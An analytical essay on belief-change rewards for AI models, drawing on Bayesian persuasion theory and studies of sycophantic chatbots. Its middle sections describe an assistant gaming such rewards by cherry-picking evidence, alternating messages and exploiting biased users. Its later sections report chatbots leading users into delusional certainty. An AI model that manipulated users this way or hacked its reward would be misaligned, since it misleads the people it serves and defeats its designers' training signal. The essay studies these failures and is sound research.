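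Michael Thaler, who ran the card experiments with Augenblick and Lazarus, designed a test that avoids most of the difficulty. He asked Americans factual questions on political topics and had them give estimates they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was higher, or lower, than their estimate. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants had to judge which. Since each participant considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, a Bayesian could infer nothing about the source from the message, whatever their prior. But participants judged a message more likely to be true when it favoured their own party.

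## What breaks in the reward when the listener is not Bayesian?

A tenant is a Bayesian listener if they have the right prior, apply Bayes' rule without error, and correctly understand the assistant's signalling scheme. With such a tenant, three mathematical facts limit what the assistant can earn from a belief-change reward. Pushing a claim earns nothing on average, a size reward can be earned only by giving information, and the reward still available shrinks to zero as the tenant's uncertainty does. The proofs all rely on Bayes' rule, and each fact fails for some of the kinds of listener that psychologists have found.

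### What a Bayesian listener guarantees

Let p be the tenant's prior probability of a leak, and let P(m | leak) be the probability that the assistant sends message m when there is one. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

q(m) = p × P(m | leak) / P(m)

To find the average posterior, weight each q(m) by P(m), the probability of the message. P(m) then cancels, and the probabilities P(m | leak) add up to 1:

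Σ P(m) × q(m) = p × Σ P(m | leak) = p

This proves the martingale property for every signalling scheme, so a direction reward of q − p averages zero whichever one the assistant uses. In the nightly water meter report, the rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the more frequent falls to 0.06 cancel out on average.

The result depends on rewarding the change in probability. If the reward were the change in the logarithm of the probability, the same nightly report would get −0.78 bits on average, and the assistant would do better to say nothing. The result also depends on the tenant knowing how the assistant chooses what to report. If the assistant picks from seven nights while the tenant thinks it checked only one, the tenant's belief averages 0.43 after the report, and the assistant's average reward is +0.23 even though the tenant applies Bayes' rule correctly.

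For the size reward, average the KL divergence over messages in the same way, writing s for the state of the pipe:

Σ P(m) Σ P(s | m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)] = Σ P(s, m) log₂ [P(s, m) / (P(s) P(m))]

The right-hand side is the definition of mutual information, and it also equals the average fall in entropy. The tenant's entropy falls from 0.72 bits at a belief of 0.2 to an average of 0.54 bits after the nightly report, so the report carries 0.18 bits of information.

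*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) examines which measures of information correspond to the value of news in some decision. KL divergence does, and so does the squared change in belief. Plain distance does not, although it is the simplest reward for the size of a belief change and the one that market making uses. Suppose somebody tosses two coins, and the listener's belief that both are heads starts at 0.25. If the sender reports both coins at once, the belief moves by 0.375 on average. If the sender reports them one at a time, the two moves add up to 0.5 on average. The average KL reward is 0.81 bits either way. The paper shows that the measures that correspond to the value of news in some decision are the only payment schemes that never reward a sender for delaying information. Christiano worried that a sender could gain by giving information in small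 pieces. With a Bayesian listener, a KL reward removes that gain, but a distance reward does not.

The third guarantee comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement by the squared change in belief and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the listener is certain. For any single step, algebra gives

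(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

The left-hand side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right-hand side averages zero for a Bayesian by the martingale property, so on average belief moves as much as uncertainty falls. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the expected total movement can't exceed the starting uncertainty, p(1 − p), however long the conversation. That is 0.16 for a tenant whose belief starts at 0.2. The same argument with KL divergence and entropy caps the expected total reward at 0.72 bits for this tenant, and at 1 bit for any yes-or-no question.

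A single conversation can exceed the cap, but rarely by much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5 per cent chance of total movement above about 2.07, roughly the total from thirteen swings between 0.3 and 0.7. They think the true limit is closer to eight swings.

The cap applies to probabilities. If the designer asks what the tenant expects the repair to cost, and rewards squared changes in that figure, the designer can't know in advance how large the total could get. The limit depends on how uncertain the tenant was about the cost, which the designer can't tell from a single figure.

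### The size reward pays for over-reaction

Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, interpret mutual information as the reduction in expected inaccuracy. A size reward relies on this interpretation, which is safe when a computer does the updating. For example, *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) uses expected information gain to choose which questions about cause and effect to ask a human expert. The listener is a program that applies Bayes' rule to the expert's answers, so the interpretation holds to the extent that the program's approximations and its model of the expert are accurate.

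Now suppose the tenant starts at a probability of 0.5 and buys a leak detector that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The assistant truthfully reports the detector's reading. A Bayesian tenant moves to 0.6 or 0.4, and the size reward is 0.029 bits. A tenant with b = 3 cubes the likelihood ratio of 1.5, gets odds of 3.375 to 1, and moves to 0.77 or 0.23. For the same reading, the size reward is then 0.224 bits, almost eight times as much.

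The detector is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Under log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, a tenant whose belief is 0.5 has a loss of 1.00 bit. A Bayesian's expected loss after the reading is 0.97 bits. The tenant with b = 3 has a loss of 0.37 bits when the detector is right and 2.13 bits when it is wrong. The average is 1.08 bits, so this tenant is worse informed than before the assistant said anything.

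Two divergences account for the difference. The real gain in accuracy is

D(correct posterior ‖ prior) − D(correct posterior ‖ tenant's belief)

which here is 0.029 − 0.105 = −0.076 bits. The second term is the cost of holding the wrong belief, and it is zero for a Bayesian. The size reward leaves it out, and measures how far the belief moved instead of how far it should have moved.

| b | Belief after a reading for a leak | Size reward (bits) | Real gain in accuracy (bits) |
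|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.007 | +0.022 |
| 1 (Bayes) | 0.60 | 0.029 | +0.029 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.110 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.224 | −0.076 |

For weak evidence and even prior odds, the size reward grows roughly with b², while the gain in accuracy is proportional to 2b − b². The gain peaks at b = 1 and falls to zero at about b = 2. Beyond that, the reward keeps growing as the listener becomes less accurate.

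The value b = 3 is an illustration. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiments, b is about 1.1 for a 60 per cent signal, which would make the size reward about a fifth too high. For the 51-to-49 card, b is about 1.9, so the size reward is 3.6 times what the information is worth, and the listener gains about a fifth of the accuracy that a Bayesian would. Participants who got none of three reasoning questions right put 0.52 more weight on weak signals than those who got all three right, so a sender would earn more by giving the same hint to less careful readers.

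With strong evidence, the error goes the other way. At odds of 20 to 1, the fitted listener's belief reaches only 0.88 instead of 0.95, and the reward is 0.48 bits for a message worth 0.72. Per bit of real information, the size reward is therefore more than five times as large for the 51-to-49 hint as for the 20-to-1 evidence. The strong message still gets a far larger total reward, because the hint carries so little information. The distortion matters most when a sender has many hints or no strong evidence.

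A message can also earn a size reward when it contains no information. If Griffin and Tversky's participants had believed the 90 per cent prior before an uninformative sample lowered their belief to 60 per cent, the sample would have earned a reward of 0.45 bits, even though it would have reduced their expected accuracy by 0.33 bits.

### The direction reward pays for drift

Suppose the tenant starts with a belief of 0.5 that the pipe leaks, hopes it does, and gives good news full weight but bad news only half. A detector reading that indicates a leak raises the tenant's belief to 0.60, and one that indicates no leak lowers it to 0.45. The two readings are equally likely, so the tenant's belief averages 0.525 after one truthful report. A direction reward for "the pipe leaks" therefore averages +0.025 per message instead of zero.

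This drift can overwhelm the evidence. Suppose there is no leak, and the assistant honestly passes on a series of independent readings, leaving none out. Forty per cent of the readings wrongly indicate a leak, and each of these adds 0.41 to the natural logarithm of the tenant's odds, while each correct reading subtracts only 0.20. The log odds therefore rise by 0.04 per reading on average, and after a hundred readings the average log odds correspond to a belief of 0.98 that there is a leak. A Bayesian who saw the same readings would be almost certain that the pipe was sound.

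An anchor produces drift without any evidence. If the plumber's leaflet gives the tenant an anchor of 0.9 and w is 0.8, a message with no information moves the tenant's belief from 0.50 to 0.58. To move a Bayesian that far, the assistant would need a signal that was right 58 per cent of the time, and that signal would be equally likely to lower the belief by 0.08. With the anchor, the assistant earns +0.08 every time.

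Biases that favour neither side can also cause drift when the prior is not 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin give an example with the same numbers as the tenant's water meter, a prior of 0.2 and a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. A listener who doubles the strength of the evidence (b = 2) moves to 0.80 or 0.015, which averages 0.27 instead of 0.2. The over-reactions do not cancel out because the surprising message moves the belief much further than the expected one. In general, over-reaction and base-rate neglect pull the average belief toward 0.5, while under-reaction and an overconfident prior push it away. A sender with a direction reward could therefore gain by bringing up claims that an over-reacting listener thinks unlikely.

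The linear rule is an exception because it mixes the prior with the Bayesian posterior. Both average p, so a cautious tenant who follows this rule does not drift after the first message. Drift also does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. *Divisible Updating* describes non-Bayesian listeners whose beliefs break the martingale property but still converge on the truth as evidence accumulates. Even with these listeners, a direction reward can be too high for a while.

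One advantage of direction rewards over size rewards is that they count only the overall change in belief, as Liu and colleagues' scheme does, so the total reward from a tenant who starts at 0.5 can never exceed 0.5.

### Back and forth past the cap

A size reward is positive for movement in either direction. If the assistant can choose which detector readings to pass on, it can alternate between one for a leak and one against. The belief of the tenant with b = 3 then moves from 0.5 to 0.77 and back to 0.5. The assistant gets 0.224 bits for the first move and 0.252 for the return. By the fifth message the total has passed 1 bit, the most the assistant could get on average from a Bayesian for a complete answer. After a hundred messages the total is about 24 bits, although the tenant's belief is back at 0.5.

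The same trick works on a tenant who applies Bayes' rule but takes each reading at face value, though the rewards are smaller and the total passes 1 bit only at the thirty-fifth message. A Bayesian tenant who understands the speaker would realise that the assistant was choosing the readings and would stop responding to them, so the trick would not work.

Honest reports can also exceed the cap if the listener forgets earlier evidence. Augenblick and Rabin consider an extreme form of base-rate neglect, a = 0, in which the listener's belief depends only on the latest message. Suppose leaks and sound pipes are equally common, and the water meter gives the right answer on 80 per cent of nights. The tenant's belief in a leak is 0.8 after a night when the meter turned and 0.2 after a night when it stood still. The reading changes from one night to the next 32 per cent of the time, and each change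 earns the assistant 1.2 bits. Truthful reporting therefore earns it 0.38 bits a night, or about 38 bits in a hundred nights. A Bayesian would be nearly sure of the answer after a week or two, and further reports would earn almost nothing.

The forgetful tenant is well calibrated, meaning that the things they give an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time. Calibration is the usual check on probabilities, but it doesn't detect the fault in how the tenant's beliefs follow one another.

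Milder neglect of the prior has the same effect more slowly. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who underweight their prior every time new evidence arrives. Under a natural version of the model, their beliefs reflect the most recent signals and never settle. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, listeners see twenty signals that are each right 75 per cent of the time and then learn the truth. When the weight on the prior is a = 0.95, total movement is 14 per cent above the Bayesian amount. When a = 0.75, it is 144 per cent above, and the excess keeps growing with the number of signals. Over-reaction to the signals adds less movement, 27 per cent above the Bayesian amount when the weight on each signal is b = 1.25.

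### Testing listeners for excess movement

A designer can use the same equation to test whether a group of listeners is Bayesian. The designer records their beliefs over many questions, adds up the squared changes and subtracts the total fall in uncertainty. If the listeners are Bayesian, the average difference, which Augenblick and Rabin call excess movement, should be close to zero. The designer doesn't need to know what the listeners read or what they should have concluded from it.

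By this test, the forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty could account for. Forecasters whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show excess movement in the second. The excess was much smaller, about 5 per cent, for probabilities from a large sports betting market.

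One step is often not enough for this test. Excess movement in a step is (1 − 2p)(q − p), which is the direction reward multiplied by 1 − 2p. From a prior of 0.5 the multiplier is zero, so the listener passes wherever their belief moves, even if it jumps to 0.99. The tenant with b = 3 moves by 0.27, which is 0.074 when squared, and the tenant's uncertainty also falls by 0.074, from 0.250 to 0.176.

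The error appears when the tenant's belief changes again. Suppose a plumber opens the wall and reveals the truth. The tenant gives a probability of 0.77 to the state the detector indicated, but the detector is right only 60 per cent of the time. The expected squared movement to the truth is therefore 0.269, while only 0.176 of uncertainty is left to remove. Over both steps, movement is 0.343, which is 37 per cent above the cap of 0.25. Later messages can also reveal the error, since the tenant no longer starts from 0.5. But a designer learns nothing from the test by asking for one belief before a message and one after, on questions where people start out undecided.

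The test also needs a fair amount of data. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin ask for a total movement of at least 3, which is what a dozen questions should produce if beliefs start at 0.5 and end in certainty. Mild biases take more data to detect. The test detected b = 1.2 in 62 per cent of simulations with 100 sequences of beliefs, but in only 10 per cent with 10 sequences. It rarely detects a wrong prior, and it passes a listener who ignores a message. If the truth isn't known, it also passes a tenant who trusts a cherry-picking assistant, because that tenant's beliefs are what a Bayesian would hold if the assistant were honest.

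Careless reporting is also a problem for both the test and the reward. If a tenant's stated probability varies around the real belief with a standard deviation of σ, each step adds 2σ² to the measured movement. With σ at five percentage points, fifty uninformative messages add 0.25, which is the whole cap for an undecided listener. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct for this by using the fact that random errors tend to reverse at the next report. The uncorrected test had classed a simulated rational agent as over-reacting, but the corrected test gave a result close to zero for the same agent.

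Akke and colleagues then applied the test to five language models that were choosing chemistry and biology experiments, using another model to estimate their beliefs from their written reasoning. All five over-reacted to new data. Choosing experiments is a different task from reading an argument, but the listeners in training runs with belief-change rewards have so far also been models, so designers have reason to test a simulated listener before training a sender on it.

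### Each reward under each bias

The table gives averages over the two possible reports for the earlier example of the tenant at 0.2 who receives one honest report on the water meter. The direction reward, which is for the claim that the pipe leaks, should be zero. The size reward should equal the real gain in accuracy, shown in the last column.

| Tenant | Direction reward (probability) | Size reward (bits) | Real gain in accuracy (bits) |
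|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear rule, w = 0.5 | 0, unaffected | 0.05, underpays | 0.13 |
| Under-reaction, b = 0.5 | −0.02, underpays | 0.05, underpays | 0.14 |
| Over-reaction, b = 2 | +0.07, overpays | 0.55, overpays | 0.04 |
| Base-rate neglect, a = 0.5 | +0.09, overpays | 0.26, overpays | 0.14 |
| Overconfident prior, a = 2 | −0.13, underpays | 0.16, overpays | 0.04 |
| Anchored at 0.9, w = 0.8 | +0.14, overpays | 0.16, overpays | 0.07 |
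| Motivated, b = 0.5 for unwelcome news | +0.04, overpays | 0.13, underpays | 0.17 |
| Confirmation bias, misreads half of contrary reports | −0.07, underpays | 0.15, overpays | 0.01 |

If the designer chose "no leak" as the claim, every sign in the direction column would flip, and rewards that were too high would become too low. The size reward has no such symmetry, and its errors can be hard to notice. The assistant gets an average reward of 0.15 or 0.16 bits from tenants with an overconfident prior, an anchor or confirmation bias, close to the 0.18 it would get from a Bayesian. A designer who looked only at these averages would see nothing unusual, although the tenant with confirmation bias has learned almost nothing.

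## Would a perfectly Bayesian user be safe?

No sender can move a Bayesian listener toward a claim on average if the listener understands how the sender chooses its messages. But even when the listener has no bias, the sender can change how often the listener becomes sure enough to act, and can also shift the listener's average belief if the listener misunderstands how the sender chooses its messages.

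### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report everything he finds.

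If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30 per cent. He does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so an incriminating result raises her probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

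| Investigation | Judge's average belief in guilt | Size reward (bits) | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's best | 0.30 | 0.28 | 60% | 70% |
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.88 | 30% | 100% |

The martingale property holds in every row. In the middle row, the judge believes 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40, which averages to the prior of 0.3. A direction reward for "guilty" would therefore average zero whatever the prosecutor did, but a reward for each conviction would give him twice as much for the partial investigation as for one that fully revealed the truth.

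The judge learns something from the partial investigation, but her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had heard nothing, because thirty wrongful convictions have replaced thirty wrongful acquittals. A Bayesian who knows the signalling scheme can't expect to decide worse by listening, since she could always ignore the message. She can be worse off only compared with how she would have decided if the sender had told her more. If the judge had a known bias, the sender would usually choose a different investigation.

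### Why rewards for actions escape the guarantee

A signalling scheme splits the prior into several posteriors that average back to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, for any set of posteriors with that average, some scheme produces them.

The best split can be read off a graph of the sender's payoff against the listener's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. To find what he gets from splitting the judge's belief in two, mark the two posteriors on the graph and join them with a straight line. The height of the line above the prior is his average payoff. At a prior of 0.3, the highest such line runs from a belief of 0 to a belief of 0.5, and its height is 0.6. Repeating this for every prior p gives a curve called the concave closure:

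V(p) = 2p for p up to 0.5, and 1 for p above 0.5

A sender gains from persuasion wherever the concave closure lies above the original payoff. The prosecutor gains at any prior between 0 and 0.5.

The same graph shows why other rewards lead to different schemes. A direction reward is a straight line, which is its own concave closure, so the sender has nothing to gain. A reward for the change in the logarithm of the probability curves downward, so the sender does best by staying silent. A size reward in KL form curves upward, so with a Bayesian listener the sender does best by revealing everything it can.

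A payoff that depends on an action usually jumps at certain points as beliefs change, because people either book a plumber or don't. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the listener has a finite number of options, the sender can almost always gain if there is any information it would want the listener to have.

Suppose a plumbing firm provides the tenant's assistant and rewards it whenever the tenant books a visit. The tenant initially believes there is a 0.2 probability of a leak and books if that probability reaches 0.5. The tenant would book 20 per cent of the time if the assistant always revealed the truth, and 32 per cent of the time with the honest nightly meter report. The assistant earns the most reward by using a test that detects every leak and gives a false alarm for one sound pipe in four, which raises bookings to 40 per cent. The assistant says nothing false, and the tenant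 may know exactly how the test works.

A direction reward can also have steps if people report their beliefs in round numbers. Suppose the tenant rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, and the assistant uses a scheme that moves the belief from 0.20 to 0.25 four times in five and to 0 otherwise. The real belief still averages 0.20, but the tenant reports 0.25 as 0.3, so the reported belief averages 0.24. The rounding therefore earns the assistant 0.04 per message on average.

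Developers already train models with rewards based on the listener's actions. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) have one language model try to persuade another, which then chooses one of seven stances on a claim. The persuader's reward is the score of the chosen stance minus the score expected without a message.

A designer can change the AI's payoff, which the judge can't do for the prosecutor. Eric Neyman made this point in reply to Tadepalli, and suggested penalising the AI heavily if it refuses to reveal the state of the world. But the designer must then be able to tell when the AI has held something back. Charlie Steiner doubted that upward-curving payoffs would help much. He thought they might either work only in simple, unimportant cases or require the designer to already know which beliefs people should have.

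### Commitment

The prosecutor gets his 60 per cent conviction rate only because he commits to an investigation before he knows the result and can't hide or alter what it finds. If he could claim anything he liked, the judge would ignore him, for the reason Little gives, and acquit everyone.

Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can never gain more without it if the listener is Bayesian and understands the sender's strategy. The 60 per cent is therefore an upper limit. They also argue that the assumption fits real prosecutors fairly well, because American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused and they willingly disclose the rest.

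In other settings, commitment comes from applying one policy to many cases. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a school that decides how strictly to grade. The school may know each student's ability, but employers can still interpret a grade correctly if they know the grading policy.

A deployed language model resembles the school in that the same trained system answers a very large number of people. But employers can look up a grading policy, whereas nobody knows a language model's signalling scheme well enough to publish it. Cheng and You's listener sees the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but not the sender's policy. The upper limit doesn't protect such a listener, because the prosecutor could get everyone convicted if the judge believed whatever he told her.

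### A chatbot that agrees with the user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a listener of this kind. A user is undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds, which go as follows:

- The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
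- The chatbot sees two new data points, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
- An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one sends whichever message, true or false, most increases the user's belief in what she has just said.
- The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The chatbot is sycophantic in a fixed share of its replies. In those replies, it behaves as if it had a direction reward for whichever claim the user chooses that round, and it has no plan to convince her of any particular claim.

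Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false answer by 1.5, so she reaches 99 per cent once the replies supporting it outnumber the rest by twelve.

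Users almost never became sure of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial. This was significantly more common at every other setting, even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When all the replies were sycophantic, half of the users became sure of the false answer. The replies then contained no information and pushed each user further toward whichever answer she happened to favor at first. A chatbot that made up data at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users.

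Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements, so it could be sycophantic only by choosing the more agreeable of its two data points. This lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with sycophancy, significantly so from 0.1 upward. At least one of the two data points supports the false answer 64 per cent of the time. A chatbot that always picks the agreeable one therefore gives a user already convinced of that answer true evidence for it in 64 per cent of its replies, although only 40 per cent of all the evidence supports it.

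The table gives the share of users who would eventually become 99 per cent sure of the false answer under the same settings but with no limit on conversation length. The share within 100 rounds cannot be higher.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent data | Chatbot may state only true data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

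The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly thinks the chatbot is impartial. If she knew that it always chose the more agreeable of two true data points, she would multiply the odds on her answer by only 1.31 when it agreed with her. When it disagreed, she would know that both data points were against her and would multiply the odds on the other answer by 2.25.

A user whose belief is 0.6 moves to 0.69 after a supporting message and to 0.50 after a contrary one. The contrary message causes a slightly larger change, so a chatbot that maximised an immediate size reward would contradict her instead. Her belief would go back and forth, like that of the tenant whose assistant alternated its readings.

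In other models, too, the harm comes from the user's mistaken view of the speaker. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user forms a hypothesis and the AI replies with examples generated as if the hypothesis were true. A Bayesian who treats the examples as a fair sample becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) considers two users who lean in opposite directions and ask the same AI for an estimate. The AI shifts its answer toward each user's leaning by an amount β, and each user corrects for the shift they expect, β̂. If w is the weight they give the advice and Δ is the initial gap between them, the gap changes by

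w × [2(β − β̂) − Δ]

If the users expect the right amount of sycophancy, the advice brings them closer together, as honest advice would. They move apart only if the AI shifts its answers more than they expect, by over half the initial gap between them.

### When the user knows about the sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She first treats every rate of sycophancy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then learns about the rate and the question together.

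The informed user's risk of false certainty was much lower than the naive user's. With a chatbot that could invent data, her risk was significantly above the impartial baseline only for sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher rates it declined, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. Sycophancy was harder to detect in a chatbot restricted to true data, and the risk stayed above the baseline for all rates from 0.2 upward. The chatbot restricted to true data therefore misled the informed user more than the one that could invent data, the reverse of the result for the naive user.

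Chandra and colleagues compare this to the prosecutor and the judge, and conclude that even an ideal reasoner who knows the chatbot's strategy is vulnerable. This is true, but Bayes' rule keeps the effect small. Someone who starts undecided and has a correct model of the speaker has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 on a false answer, however long the conversation lasts. The informed user's model is correct on average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so her average risk across those rates can't exceed about 1 per cent. It can be higher at some rates only if it is lower at others. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a chatbot has a billion users.

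Selective disclosure to a listener who understands it can double the number of convictions, but it rarely makes anyone certain of something false. The chatbot in this simulation misleads a large share of users only if they misunderstand how it chooses its replies. Telling users about sycophancy would therefore help them, but a similar warning would not help the judge, who already knows how the prosecutor chose his investigation.

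A rational user may even give an AI a reason to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a user who checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. Under some conditions, this is a Bayesian's best response. Checks hurt a less reliable AI because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so it does best by shifting them toward what the user already believes.

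### Comparison with real chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of them belonged to a support group. A language model labelled each message using a list of 28 behaviours. In a test sample, its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

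The logs support the assumption that chatbots agree with users very often. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and about 65 per cent praised or encouraged the user. These figures do not directly estimate the sycophantic share in the simulation, because a message can praise someone without giving them a reason to change their belief.

A simulated conversation of 100 rounds has 200 messages. The median conversation in the logs had 14, but the longest had 5,067, and the most active user exchanged more than 121,000 messages over 984 conversations. For these users, the simulation may understate how long a false belief had to grow. The simulation also fixes the length in advance, whereas in the logs the length seems to depend on what the two sides say. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing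 romantic interest as after other messages.

The simulated chatbot has no memory, so if the user expresses a doubt, a sycophantic reply immediately supports it. Real chatbots seem less flexible. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in the same project to estimate how much each side's delusional messages raised the chance of further ones. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than one turn. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages took 2.5 turns to halve and accumulated into the largest effect of all. On average, those earlier messages raised the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion by a factor of about 3, compared with about 1.3 for the user's messages.

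The simulation therefore gives users a way out that these people may not have had. One of them showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. This supports the feedback loop in the simulation, but it doesn't prove causation, since the method shows only that one side's messages help predict the other's. Testing causation with an experiment that tried to produce delusions would be unethical.

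The simulation is least realistic about evidence, because its user knows exactly how strongly each data point bears on the question. In the logs, people came to believe that a chatbot was conscious or that they had invented faster-than-light travel, and much of the chatbot's support for these beliefs was praise or claims about itself. The chatbot told users in 37.5 per cent of its messages that they or their ideas had grand significance, and nobody can say what likelihood ratio a reader should assign to such a message.

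We also can't estimate from the logs how often any of this happens, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and there was no comparison group. And since the logs contain what people wrote but not how probable they thought it was, we can't tell whether these 19 people reasoned correctly from a mistaken view of the chatbot or whether biases in their own updating also contributed.

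## When does a known bias help the sender?

A prosecutor who designs an investigation to maximise convictions can get a Bayesian judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants when only 30 per cent are guilty. If the judge makes mistakes with probabilities, and the prosecutor knows which ones, he can design the investigation around them. Some biases help him, but others make the judge harder to mislead and can make her verdicts more accurate than a Bayesian judge's.

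### Systematic distortions

The concave closure, the economists' method for finding a sender's best scheme, also works for many biased listeners, as de Clippel and Zhang showed in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2020). It works whenever the bias is a systematic distortion, meaning that the listener's final belief depends only on the prior and the correct Bayesian posterior. Write p for the prior, x for the correct posterior and D(x) for the belief the listener actually reaches. Three of the rules from earlier sections then look like this:

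| Rule | Belief when the correct posterior is x |
|---|---|
| Linear | D(x) = (1 − w) × p + w × x |
| Anchored | D(x) = (1 − w) × anchor + w × x |
| Grether | odds of D(x) = (prior odds)^(a − b) × (odds of x)^b |

De Clippel and Zhang also give a test for whether a rule belongs to the class. Two messages with the same likelihood ratio must have the same effect, whatever their wording and whatever else the sender might have found. For example, a clue that turns up in 80 per cent of guilty cases and 20 per cent of innocent ones must change the judge's belief as much as a clue that turns up in 8 and 2 per cent respectively.

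Divisible updating passes this test because each correct posterior leads to only one belief. A Bayesian whose prior differs from the sender's also passes, as does a person who works out the right posterior but gives small probabilities too much weight when deciding. Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias fails because the listener misreads contrary evidence only some of the time, so one correct posterior can lead to two different beliefs. As a substitute, de Clippel and Zhang suggest an anchored rule whose anchor is certainty in whichever state the listener already thinks more likely.

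We can find the sender's best scheme by plotting the sender's payoff against the correct posterior x, using the action the listener takes when she believes D(x), and then taking the concave closure of this graph as before. This works because the correct posteriors still have to average to the prior, whatever the listener does with them. Since D usually depends on the prior, each prior needs its own graph. The result also has to beat the sender's payoff from staying silent, and for an anchored listener silence and an empty message have different effects.

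With a direction reward, the graph is D. It is a straight line for a Bayesian and under the linear rule, so the sender can gain nothing. For the tenant who starts at 0.2 and doubles the strength of evidence (b = 2), D is S-shaped. The steepest line from the origin that touches the curve meets it at x = 0.45, where the tenant's belief is 0.72. The assistant can reach that point with a test that catches every leak and raises a false alarm for 31 per cent of sound pipes. The tenant's belief then averages 0.32, so the average reward is +0.12 per message, compared with +0.07 for the honest nightly meter report.

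### Three judges

Suppose each judge convicts when her own belief in guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and as many innocent ones as it can while the judge still convicts everyone it incriminates. The defendants it does not incriminate are therefore certainly innocent. Since the correct posteriors average to 0.3, the conviction rate is 0.3 divided by the lowest correct posterior at which the judge convicts.

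A conservative judge follows the linear rule with w = 0.7:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7x = 0.5, so x = 0.41 / 0.7 = 0.586, and 0.3 / 0.586 = 51 per cent

For the Bayesian, x = 0.5 and the rate is 60 per cent. An over-inferring judge follows the Grether rule with a = 1 and b = 2, so she squares the likelihood ratio L:

(3/7) × L² = 1, so L = 1.53

The correct odds are then 3/7 × 1.53 = 0.65, which makes x = 0.396, and 0.3 / 0.396 = 76 per cent.

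| Judge | Correct posterior needed | Convictions | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, w = 0.7 | 0.586 | 51% | 21 | 79% |
| Bayesian | 0.500 | 60% | 30 | 70% |
| Over-inferring, b = 2 | 0.396 | 76% | 46 | 54% |

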